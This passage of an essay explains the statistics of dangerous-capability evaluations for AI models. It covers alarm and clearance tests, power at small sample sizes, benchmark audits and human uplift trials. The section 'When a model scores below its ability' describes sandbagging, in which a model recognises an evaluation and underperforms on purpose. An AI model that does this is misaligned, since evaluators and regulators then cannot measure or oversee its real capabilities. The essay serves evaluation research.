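Both forms of danger are plausible for AI models. A new general-purpose model tends to improve at many things together, which favours the sum. Training on a narrow set of laboratory protocols might raise only one skill, but that skill could be the one an attacker lacked. To cover both cases, the developer can run both tests with a false-alarm rate of 2.5% each and act if either raises an alarm, which keeps the combined false-alarm rate to at most 5%. The combination has at least 59% power against a rise of 3 in one skill and at least 88% against a rise of 1 in all ten. In each case it has slightly less power than the better-suited test alone, but it avoids the low power of the other test.

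For very large sets of measurements, Arias-Castro and colleagues recommend a compromise called higher criticism. It counts how many scores exceed some level, compares this with the number expected by chance, and repeats this at every level to find the largest excess. Their theory describes the limit as the number of measurements grows indefinitely, but applied loosely to 10,000 measurements, it favours the sum of squares if more than about 100 have shifted, the highest score if no more than about 10 have, and higher criticism in between. With ten skills, splitting the false-alarm budget is easier to explain and probably works about as well.

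### Four general ways to choose a test

Statisticians have four standard methods for problems where no test is best against every alternative. In the table, θ is the strength and form of the danger, f_θ(y) is the probability of results y if the danger is θ, and f0(y) is the probability of y if the model is acceptable. Each method raises an alarm when the quantity in the second column exceeds a constant, which the developer sets to get the false-alarm rate it wants.

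| Method | Quantity | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally most powerful test | Slope of ln f_θ(y) as θ rises from the acceptable level | Detecting very small uplift | Can miss large uplift |
| Maximin test | Σ w(θ) f_θ(y) / f0(y), with the least favourable weights w | Guaranteeing a minimum power above the smallest uplift of concern | Can lose power against likelier dangers |
| Weighted average power | Σ w(θ) f_θ(y) / f0(y), with weights w chosen by experts | Concentrating on the dangers that matter most | Depends on the weights |
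| Generalised likelihood ratio | Largest f_θ(y) / f0(y) over all θ | Avoiding a choice of weights | No guarantee of good power |

A locally most powerful test makes the power curve rise as steeply as possible just above the acceptable level. If the ten skills all rise together, this test again uses the sum. In other problems the result can be absurd. Suppose a single score has noise that follows a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal distribution but produces far more extreme values. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the locally most powerful test raises an alarm only for scores between 0.85 and 1.17. A score of 10 doesn't raise an alarm, because a tiny shift barely changes the probability of such an extreme value. The test is optimal for shifts close to zero, which matter least to a safety evaluator. In their own field, Arias-Castro and colleagues make a similar complaint about a locally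 most powerful test whose developers never said how small an effect had to be for the test to be optimal.

A maximin test has the highest possible minimum power across all the dangers that the developer wants to guard against. The developer finds it by applying the Neyman-Pearson lemma to the mixture of dangers that is hardest to detect. In the running example, the hardest case is the smallest uplift of concern, so the cutoff of 16 is the maximin test at its false-alarm rate. If the smallest success rate of concern is 20%, the guaranteed minimum power is 87%. Without a gap between acceptable and dangerous models, there would be almost no guarantee, because a model that succeeds 10.1% of the time sets off the alarm hardly more often than one that succeeds 10% of the time.

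Lehmann and Romano (2022), in *The Minimax Principle*, work out a case much like the ten skills, in which exactly one score has risen, by a known amount ξ. The hardest mixture gives each skill the same weight, and the best test sums exp(ξ × score) over all the skills. If ξ is 3, a score of 3 adds about 8,100 to the total and a score of 1 adds about 20, so the result depends mostly on the highest score.

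The guarantee applies only to the set of dangers the developer has described. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that the sum of squares is the maximin test if danger means that the squared shifts add up to at least some minimum. If danger instead means that at least one shift is large, the highest score is the maximin test when there are many measurements. In the ten-skill example, the sum of squares would detect either dangerous model about half the time, which is worse for these two models than splitting the false-alarm budget between the sum and the highest score.

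Weighted average power uses the same formula as the maximin test, but experts choose the weights. They might give a rise in the skill that real attackers most often lack five times the weight of a rise in any other. This brings some prior judgement back into the method, though less than a full Bayesian analysis requires, because the experts judge how much each danger matters relative to the others without having to estimate how likely the model is to be dangerous at all. A regulator could publish the weights in advance, along with the cutoff.

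The same approach works when acceptable models vary. Stanford University's *STATS 300A Lecture 14* (2015) puts weights on the possible acceptable values, averages their distributions into one, and finds the most powerful test for that average distribution. The tester must then check the false-alarm rate for each acceptable value, because a test can meet the limit on average but exceed it for some values.

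The generalised likelihood ratio, which Neyman and Pearson introduced in 1928, compares the best explanation of the data that involves danger with the best explanation that doesn't. It needs no weights, and for many textbook problems it gives the same test as other methods. But the test still depends on which dangers the developer allows for. It uses the sum of the scores if the developer assumes that all ten skills rise equally, and the highest score if the developer assumes that only one rises.

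The generalised test can also fail badly. *On likelihood ratio tests* (Lehmann, 2006) proves that in some problems it flags a smaller share of dangerous cases than of acceptable ones. In one example, an acceptable model's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One kind of dangerous model has a probability density of 1.5√x, which favours high scores, and another has the mirror image, which favours low scores. The generalised test uses whichever dangerous density is higher at the observed score. That value is greatest near 0 and 1, so the test raises its alarms there, but each kind of dangerous model almost never scores at the end it disfavours. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test catches 4.1% of dangerous models, fewer than a developer would catch by ignoring the score and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time. The test that averages the two likelihoods raises an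 alarm for scores near the middle and catches 5.3%. Neither test is useful in practice, but only the averaging test makes the best use of the score.

Lehmann concludes that averaging deserves more attention than it gets, but concedes that someone has to choose the weights when there is no natural symmetry between the alternatives. This seems acceptable for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because experts on the threat ought to have opinions about which capabilities matter most.

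### When a model scores below its ability

All of these power figures hold only if the evaluation brings out the model's full capability. Elicitation, the prompting, tools and training used for this purpose, often fails to do this fully. Suppose a model could complete 20% of the hacking attempts with good tools and enough computing time, but completes only 15% in the evaluator's set-up. The detection power then falls from 87% to 43%, the same as for a model that can complete only 15% at its best.

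The false-alarm guarantee still holds, since weak elicitation can only lower the scores of acceptable models. If the set-up also reduces an acceptable model's success rate by a quarter, from 10% to 7.5%, the false-alarm rate falls from 4.0% to 0.3%. An evaluator who makes less effort will therefore have fewer false alarms, so a low false-alarm rate can't be used to judge whether the elicitation was good.

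If the developer knew that its set-up reduced every model's successes by a quarter, it could correct for this by using a cutoff of 13. The false-alarm rate would rise back to 3.6%, and the power against the underperforming 20% model would recover to 75%. Testing reference models in exactly the same way would make this correction automatically.

The correction fails if the shortfall is larger for more capable models, and there is some evidence that it is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attack, and Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. A fixed budget may therefore hold back a new model more than the older ones used to calibrate the test.

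For its shorter hacking tasks, AISI sets a much lower limit of 2.5 million tokens and uses simple software around the model. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. With the limit in place, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and when AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, because success rates without it are too high to calculate the trend. That is a good reason when the purpose is to measure progress, but a developer that wants to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold should remove the limit, or at least raise it to what a determined attacker could afford.

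More effort doesn't always increase power. Kaur observes that a method which gets harmful results from 90% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones provides no evidence about which kind a model is. The evidence depends on the gap between the two rates. If an evaluator gives so many hints that even acceptable models complete the attack, the cutoff has to rise and the power may fall.

Models may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Vaccaro and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of standard benchmarks, since a capability hidden during testing could appear after release. Reference models can't correct for it, because the score of a reference model that isn't sandbagging can't be used to estimate how much another model is underperforming.

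Additional attempts don't help much either. If the model recognises the test in one attempt, it will probably do so in most of them, since they share the same environment. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model with a true rate of 20% recognises the evaluation and fails on purpose throughout. The power falls from 87% to 61%, and no number of attempts can raise it above 70%. Kaur argues more generally that if all the results pass through one strategy that the model adopts once it detects a test, combining several sources of evidence can't provide more information than that strategy allows.

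Ordinary weak elicitation limits detection in a similar way. Suppose a model could succeed 20% of the time but shows a rate of 15% when tested. More attempts will eventually expose it, because 15% is still above the acceptable rate. But if it shows a rate of 9%, which is below the acceptable rate, more attempts make the test less likely to flag it.

### What ten runs can detect

In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and the newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May. These results show how much power small samples have in practice. AISI reported no cutoff, so the acceptable completion rates below are assumptions.

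| Acceptable completion rate | Cutoff | False-alarm rate | Power at a true rate of 20% | Power at 30% | Power at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 of 10 | 4.9% | 89% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2 of 10 | 0.4% | 62% | 85% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 4 of 10 | 1.3% | 12% | 35% | 95% |

If a completion rate of 10% is acceptable, the May result raises an alarm but the April result of 3 out of 10 doesn't. With ten attempts, the test would reach 80% power only for models that complete the attack at least about 48% of the time, compared with just under 19% for the test with 100 attempts. But if an acceptable model should almost never complete the attack, a single completion is enough for an alarm, and ten attempts give good power even at a true rate of 20%. Small samples work much better in this second case, which is an argument for making the tasks hard, provided that dangerous models can still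 do them.

Ten runs are much less useful for measuring change. With exact 95% confidence intervals, a result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with any true completion rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with any rate from about 26% to 88%. If the newer version of Mythos Preview really had doubled its completion rate from 30% to 60%, a standard exact test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would detect the change only about 25% of the time with ten runs of each version. Reaching 80% power would take about 40 runs of each.

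Counting only complete attacks also discards information, since a run that stalls at step 31 counts the same as one that stalls at step 2. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and scores each run by how many it reaches. A test based on milestones could have more power than one based on completions. However, the steps are not independent attempts, because a model has to get past the early ones to try the later ones. The developer would need reference runs to estimate how much an acceptable model's milestone score varies.

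Very large differences in capability are obvious in small samples. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results on a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted route to a successful attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate in that set-up is above 77%. No plausible cutoff would have missed these two models. However, the test could not have given an early warning between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, because the observed success rate went directly from 0% to 100%.

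AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This fits with weak elicitation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists better supporting software, larger budgets and human guidance as things that could improve the results further. But it also reports that a misconfigured router made the task easier than AISI intended, by letting the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Such mistakes raise scores, so unlike weak elicitation, they can break the false-alarm guarantee.

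Cost is probably not the main reason for using so few runs. Help Net Security gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to solve the network once. At those prices, 100 runs would cost about $17,000 or $43,000, which is little compared with the harm of pausing a frontier model by mistake or releasing a dangerous one. Time may be a tighter limit, since GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and evaluators often have only brief access before a release. They could run many attempts in parallel if they had enough copies of the network. More runs would add little for a model that succeeds every time, but for one close to the capability threshold they could raise the chance of detection from 12% to 87%.

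## Which error should be fixed, and how much can a clean result rule out?

The absence of an alarm doesn't show that a model is safe. With 100 attempts and a cutoff of 16 successes, a model with a true success rate of 15% fails to trigger the alarm 57% of the time. The false-alarm rate doesn't limit this error because that rate applies only to acceptable models.

A Neyman-Pearson test guarantees a low error rate for whichever hypothesis the tester presumes true. The other error rate can be very high, depending on the sample size and how far apart the two hypotheses are. A regulator who wants a guarantee against the release of dangerous models must therefore presume that a model is dangerous until its score is low enough to suggest otherwise.

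### The clearance test

Suppose experts consider a model dangerous if its true success rate is at least 20%, and a regulator accepts at most a 5% chance of clearing such a model. A model with a rate of exactly 20% gets 13 or fewer successes in 100 attempts 4.7% of the time, and 14 or fewer 8.0% of the time. The developer may therefore clear the model at 13 or fewer successes. Models with higher true rates score this low less often, so the 5% limit holds for them too.

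This rule clears an acceptable model with a true rate of 10% about 88% of the time. If experts think danger starts at 15%, the test becomes much less useful. A model with a true rate of 15% scores 9 or less 5.5% of the time, which is too often, so the developer may clear a model only at 8 or fewer successes. An acceptable 10% model scores that low only 32% of the time. To clear it 80% of the time, the developer would need about 280 attempts.

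*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that the best clearance rule is to clear a model when it has few successes. No other procedure that uses at most 100 attempts and has the same limit on false clearance can clear a safer model more often, whatever that model's true rate is. Strictly, the best rule also needs a weighted coin flip at the borderline score, like the alarm test. The proof is similar to the one for alarms because the likelihood ratio again depends only on the number of successes.

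The developer can get the same answer by calculating an upper confidence bound, the highest true rate compatible with the score at 95% confidence, and clearing the model if the bound is below the dangerous rate. Thirteen successes give an upper bound of 19.9%, and fourteen give about 21%. Publishing the bound is more useful than publishing the verdict, because a reader who thinks danger starts at 15% can apply that standard to the same result.

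### Scores that support neither conclusion

A developer could run both tests on the same 100 attempts. If danger starts at a 20% success rate, the developer clears the model at 13 or fewer successes and raises an alarm at 16 or more. A score of 14 or 15 rules out neither a dangerous model nor an acceptable one. If danger starts at 15%, all scores from 9 to 15 are inconclusive.

| True success rate | Clearance, if danger starts at 20% | No decision | Alarm | Clearance, if danger starts at 15% | No decision | Alarm |
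|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 8% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| 15% | 35% | 22% | 43% | 3% | 54% | 43% |
| 20% | 5% | 8% | 87% | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

If danger starts at 15%, the most likely result is "no decision", both for an acceptable 10% model and for a model exactly at the dangerous level. The developer must still decide what to do with the model, so the choice of presumption is mostly a choice about what happens after a "no decision" result. If only an alarm can stop a release, the developer releases the 15% model 57% of the time. If only clearance can permit a release, the developer holds back the 10% model 68% of the time.

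More attempts shrink the undecided zone. It disappears when the alarm test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% and at least 95% power against the smallest danger of concern, which is the standard that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. At that power, a dangerous model fails to trigger the alarm at most 5% of the time, so a result with no alarm also meets the requirement for clearance. Because both errors are then rare, it no longer matters which hypothesis the developer presumes. In the running example, this takes about 140 attempts if danger starts at 20%, and nearly 500 if it starts at 15%. Adding attempts until the score leaves the zone would raise both error rates, so the developer has to choose the number beforehand or use a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks.

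With still more attempts, the two rules overlap. Given 200 attempts and a dangerous rate of 20%, the alarm starts at 28 successes, but the developer may clear the model at 30 or fewer. A score of 29 therefore triggers both. The true rate is then probably between 10% and 20%, so the two results are consistent. But the experts never decided what to do about such a model, and they should do so before the test.

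### The case for presuming danger, and its cost

Vaccaro and colleagues consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but they ask for large studies instead of presuming danger from the start. They presume danger only after a study finds no significant effect, and then they want an equivalence test before anyone claims the model is safe.

In an equivalence test, the researcher starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter. In the standard version, "two one-sided tests", the researcher names a range of negligible effects and tests separately whether the true effect is below the top of the range and above the bottom. The researcher may claim that the effect is negligible only if both tests succeed. A clearance test for a dangerous capability uses only the test against the top of the range, because a model that makes attackers less successful isn't a danger.

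Suppose a trial estimates that access to a model raises novices' success rate by 4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −4 to +12. If the smallest uplift of concern is 10 points, the trial hasn't ruled it out, so the model doesn't pass. This is true even though the effect isn't statistically significant and a press release might call the result "no evidence of uplift".

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper on the ICML 2026 programme, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat absence as the claim that needs proof. They observe that evaluators readily show that a model can do something, but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't do it at a policy-relevant rate. Their test determines when the number of successes in a given number of independent attempts justifies concluding that the true rate is below a safety threshold. They derive exact tests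 and power curves for finite samples. Applying these to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were too small to support the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

Presuming danger holds back some acceptable models. Suppose a regulator tests 100 models with a true rate of 10% and ten with a true rate at the level where danger starts. If that level is 20%, the regulator holds back about 12 acceptable models and nine or ten dangerous ones, so more than half of the models held back are acceptable. If it is 15%, the regulator holds back 68 acceptable models and nearly all of the dangerous ones, so 87% of the models held back are acceptable. The developers of those 68 models could reasonably complain that the regulator blocked them because the test was too small.

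US wastewater regulators and their critics have already had this argument. Facilities test whether the wastewater they discharge harms aquatic organisms. The traditional analysis presumed that it didn't, while the Environmental Protection Agency's newer method, the Test of Significant Toxicity, presumes that it does. EPA (2010) therefore defines the test's power as its ability to correctly classify wastewater as non-toxic. Critics objected in *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST) Increases the Risk of False Permit Violations* that this presumption would make harmless facilities fail more often. This is a fair objection to any clearance test with a small sample. A facility or a developer can answer it by collecting more data, if it has the time and the regulator lets it plan a larger test.

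### What a developer gains from a weak study

The presumption also affects what kind of study a developer will want to run. The table shows both tests at different sample sizes, each with the best cutoff that keeps its guaranteed error rate to at most 5%.

| Attempts | Chance that a 20% model avoids an alarm | Chance that a 10% model gets clearance, if danger starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88% | 0% |
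| 20 | 63% | 12% |
| 50 | 44% | 62% |
| 100 | 13% | 88% |
| 200 | 1% | 99% |

Under an alarm test, a developer that wants to release its model does best with very few attempts, because even a dangerous model will then probably pass and the developer can truthfully report that it found no significant evidence of danger. Under a clearance test, ten attempts can never be enough, because a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will fail all ten 11% of the time. A developer that believes its model is acceptable therefore has a reason to pay for a large study.

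Supporters of the new wastewater test made this one of their main arguments. According to *It is time for changes in the analysis of whole effluent toxicity*, the traditional method doesn't reward precise measurement, while the reversed one gives facilities an incentive to produce good data. EPA (2024) makes the same point in its training material for the test, where "high-quality" data has high statistical power.

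Economists have studied a related problem in drug approval, where a company chooses whether to run a trial and knows more about its product than the regulator does. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A trial costs $10 million, and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, while an effective one has an 80% chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug doesn't work expects to lose $5 million and won't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. If there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one and all the companies run trials, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective, even though the test's error rates haven't changed.

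These are clearance tests, since the regulator presumes that the drug is not good enough. But a clearance test doesn't make every company want a large trial. A bluffing company has a 5% chance of approval regardless of the trial's size, so it will choose the cheapest one. Bates and colleagues expect a bluffing company to prefer small trials for this reason, and also because small trials have more variable results.

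Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derives the error rate that would deter bluffing. A company runs a trial if the probability of approval multiplied by the benefit of approval is greater than the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore keep out companies that know their product is bad by setting

probability of approving a bad product < cost of the trial / benefit of approval.

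This rule gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who has no idea what share of potential applicants are bluffing. A regulator who can estimate that share in advance should be somewhat more lenient, because the additional good approvals outweigh a few bad ones, but the best rule approaches Tetenov's as the share of bluffers approaches 100%. A limit stricter than the ratio deters no more bluffers and blocks more good products. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, estimates that the ratio is around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial, so the conventional 5% is stricter than it needs to be.

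But the ratio varies widely with profit. Bates and colleagues consider a drug worth $10 billion and trials that cost $50 million in total. If the regulator requires two successful trials, a placebo has a 0.06% chance of approval and the company expects to lose $44 million by testing one. If one success out of two is enough, the chance rises to 4.9% and the company expects to gain $444 million.

The ratio is far smaller for AI evaluations than for either kind of drug trial. At the prices Help Net Security reported for GPT-6 Astra on the simulated network, 100 attempts would cost about $43,000. If releasing the model is worth $1 billion, the ratio is 0.004%. In the running example, where a 20% success rate counts as dangerous, the developer could then clear the model only at 5 or fewer successes, and a model with an acceptable 10% success rate would be cleared only 6% of the time. Because attempts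 are cheap, the developer could solve this by running about 350 of them, which would keep the chance of clearing a dangerous model within 0.004% and still clear the 10% model 88% of the time.

Using Tetenov's formula directly for AI would be a mistake, however, because the cost of testing won't deter a developer that has already spent far more on training the model. A fine for false clearance would be a stronger deterrent, because it reduces the benefit of a bluff. The developer also may not know whether its model is dangerous. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, model a company that has only private beliefs about its product. They find that the regulator's error rates move in predictable directions on either side of a critical threshold, which makes the best threshold easy to find. They check the model against data on drug approvals. *Principal-agent hypothesis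 testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results come in, which is closer to how developers test.

A more basic difference is that Bates and colleagues assume the company can't secretly influence the outcome of the trial. In a drug trial, careless work tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the company. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, careless elicitation hides a real danger, which helps the developer under both an alarm test and a clearance test. A clearance test therefore rewards a developer for making more attempts but not better ones, so regulators need some other way to check the quality of the elicitation.

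### What zero successes can show

Some capabilities are so dangerous that even rare success is too much, and evaluators then hope to see no successes at all. A model with a true rate of p fails all n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is compatible with zero successes at 95% confidence is therefore

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n when n is large. This is the clearance test again, with the clearance score set at zero.

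Kaur applies this formula to benchmarks that count how often a model responds harmfully to a set of prompts. These benchmarks mostly measure whether the model refuses, not what it is capable of, but the statistics are the same. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench, mean the true rate is at most 0.57%, or about one in 174. With zero in 2,100 prompts, it is at most 0.14%.

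At a success rate of 0.57%, someone who tries 400 different prompts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if attempts are independent. The 0.57% limit is too low if the prompts are related. If the 520 prompts form families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, a beta-binomial model raises the limit to about 0.8%.

To work out how far a clean result should change anyone's mind, Kaur compares a dangerous rate p with an acceptable rate r × p, where r is 0.5 if the acceptable model causes half as much harm. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n, where n is the number of prompts. With 520 prompts, a dangerous rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the dangerous one a 44% chance.

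Two theorems follow from this formula. They require the evaluator to choose how small the likelihood ratio must be, written τ, and the largest feasible number of prompts, N. Kaur derives τ from the relative cost of the two errors and the prior odds of danger. The boundary between the theorems is at a harm rate of approximately

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r)).

If the dangerous rate is above this boundary, then by Theorem 1 a clean result on some feasible number of prompts provides the evidence the evaluator requires. Below the boundary, no feasible number is enough (Theorem 2). If N is 100,000, r is 0.5 and the evaluator only wants to halve the odds of danger, the boundary is about one harmful response in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

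The theorems hold for a fixed scoring rule. A stricter judge that also counts borderline responses would produce a higher rate, which could put a category of harm back above the boundary.

The next table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts are needed when r is 0.5. The last row adds how often an acceptable model, with half the dangerous rate, would get a clean result at these sample sizes.

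| Dangerous rate | Prompts needed to halve the odds of danger | Prompts needed for less than 5% false clearance | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 299,572 | 460,514 |
| Chance that an acceptable model gets a clean result | 50% | 22% | 10% |

The last row shows a practical problem with requiring zero harmful responses. A clean result on 458 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% harm rate, but a model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would produce one only a tenth of the time. A developer should use a larger sample and allow some harmful responses. With about 1,950 prompts, it could clear any model that gives 12 or fewer. This would keep the false-clearance rate below 5% and clear the 0.5% model about 81% of the time.

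A single harmful response can therefore be evidence that a model is acceptable. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a dangerous model will produce about five harmful responses to 520 prompts on average. Exactly one harmful response is about seven times as probable if the model is acceptable. Kaur calculates that with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response if the dangerous rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that rate. These comparisons apply to estimates of how often harm occurs. If the question is whether a model can do something at all, one reproducible success settles it, provided that the scoring is reliable.

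### Did existing benchmarks have enough prompts?

Kaur used the same calculations to audit eight evaluation suites. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep false clearance below 5% when the dangerous rate is 1%, but none has enough for a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a dangerous model would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

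The suites do much worse at comparing two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the power to detect the difference ranges from 15% with XSTest's 250 prompts to 59% with SafetyBench's 2,100. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer may therefore be able to show that its new model's harm rate is below 1% but not that the model is safer than the old one.

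The audit's only data about the benchmarks are their sizes, and Kaur assumes the same harm rates for all of them. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe ones that test whether models refuse too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a clean result would mean something different on each. The work is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Kaur claims no mathematical novelty and traces the zero-event bound to a 1983 medical paper. The mathematics is elementary and therefore easy to check, and the sample sizes in the table are correct under Kaur's stated assumptions.

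A harder limitation is that these bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. If harmful behaviour is concentrated in requests that the benchmark rarely includes, a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in actual use. Kaur found that two benchmarks differed substantially from a set of 9,089 real user queries. But these were ordinary queries, so the benchmarks might still resemble the requests of real attackers. No large public collection of such requests appears to exist.

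### Checking that the test could have found the danger

To address weak elicitation, Kaur proposes a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Evaluators apply the same procedure to it and record how often they elicit the capability. If they can't elicit it from the reference model, failing to elicit it from a new model is very weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate.

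Evaluators also need to know how often red-teaming succeeds with acceptable models. Suppose a full red-teaming campaign, in which experts try to get the harmful result by any method, succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur estimates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded with 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of dangerous ones, five independent failures would provide less evidence than one failure does in the first case.

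Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, doubt that evaluations can establish any upper limit on capability. Completing a task proves that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools or further training. In one published test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. A clearance test with a dangerous rate of 20% and 100 attempts in the original set-up would almost certainly have cleared the model, and a larger sample would have made clearance even more likely.

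Even a mild shortfall in elicitation can greatly increase the chance of false clearance. If a model could succeed 20% of the time but has only a 15% success rate in the test, the chance of falsely clearing it at 13 or fewer successes rises from 4.7% to 35%. Weak elicitation therefore breaks the guarantee of a clearance test, which is the one a regulator worried about dangerous models wants, though the guarantee of an alarm test still holds.

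A positive control lets the developer correct for some of this. Suppose it shows that the set-up brings out at least three-quarters of a model's ability. A dangerous model with a true success rate of 20% will then show a rate of at least 15%, so the developer should clear the model only at 8 or fewer successes. If an acceptable model with a true rate of 10% also loses a quarter of its successes, the developer will clear it 66% of the time, compared with 88% if elicitation were perfect. The correction depends on the assumption that the new model loses no more of its ability than the reference model did.

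*Safety Cases* (2024), which examines how developers could argue that an AI system is safe, similarly concludes that arguments from inability are conservative only if the developer shows a large margin of safety. Later improvements in tools could make the system more capable than it was when tested. GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, had such a margin. The AI Security Institute also accepts this kind of argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks confidence in it should fall as test results approach the relevant thresholds. Clearance is therefore easiest to justify for models that raise little concern.

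Barnett and Thiergart allow that evaluations could in principle rule out misuse of an existing model, if the evaluators are better than any attacker at bringing out its capabilities. Evaluators might have this advantage if, for example, they can remove the model's safety training and attackers can't. They lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Neither this advantage nor more attempts can solve the problem of a model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose.

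## What have human uplift trials been able to detect?

So far, human uplift trials have been able to detect large effects but not small ones. The largest public laboratory trial would probably have detected a tripling of novices' success rate from access to language models, but would probably have missed a doubling. Trials with five or ten people per group could have missed even larger effects.

### The two-arm trial

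In a two-arm trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' average results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, the difference is probably due to the model.

Suppose that each group has n people and that access to the model raises the average score by d standard deviations. If d is 0.5, the average person with the model scores higher than about 69% of people without it. The difference between the group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations, so the true effect is d × √(n/2) standard errors. An alarm test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. The power is therefore approximately

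Φ(d × √(n/2) − 1.645),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| People per arm | Power if d = 0.2 | Power if d = 0.5 | Power if d = 0.8 | Minimum detectable uplift (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 20% | 35% | 1.57 |
| 10 | 12% | 30% | 56% | 1.11 |
| 50 | 26% | 80% | 99% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 41% | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.35 |
| 310 | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.20 |

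The approximation slightly understates the minimum detectable uplift for the smallest groups. To halve that minimum, researchers need four times as many people, which is a serious obstacle when each must spend weeks in a laboratory.

If the outcome is success or failure, the power depends on both success rates, p0 without the model and p1 with it:

Φ((p1 − p0) / √([p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)]/n) − 1.645).

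With 50 people per arm, a rise from 10% to 20% has a power of only about 41%.

A stricter false-alarm rate further reduces the power of small trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.5% for novel claims, because false positives set bad precedents in a young field. With 50 people per arm, a one-sided test at that level has 47% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, and reaching 80% power would take about 94 people per arm. This standard may be sensible for a claim that AI helps students learn, but for a dangerous capability it makes a needless release delay less likely and a missed danger more likely.

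### Amazon's rule

Amazon has come closer than most developers to stating a full decision rule for an uplift trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule and applies it to an unnamed pre-release model. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The study reports 527 non-expert participants, although the group sizes in its results table add up to 531.

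Participants wrote plans for a fictional attacker, and nobody carried any of them out. Amazon's team divided them into three groups in each domain:

- The crossover group wrote a plan on day 1 with ordinary internet access and revised it on day 2 with the model.
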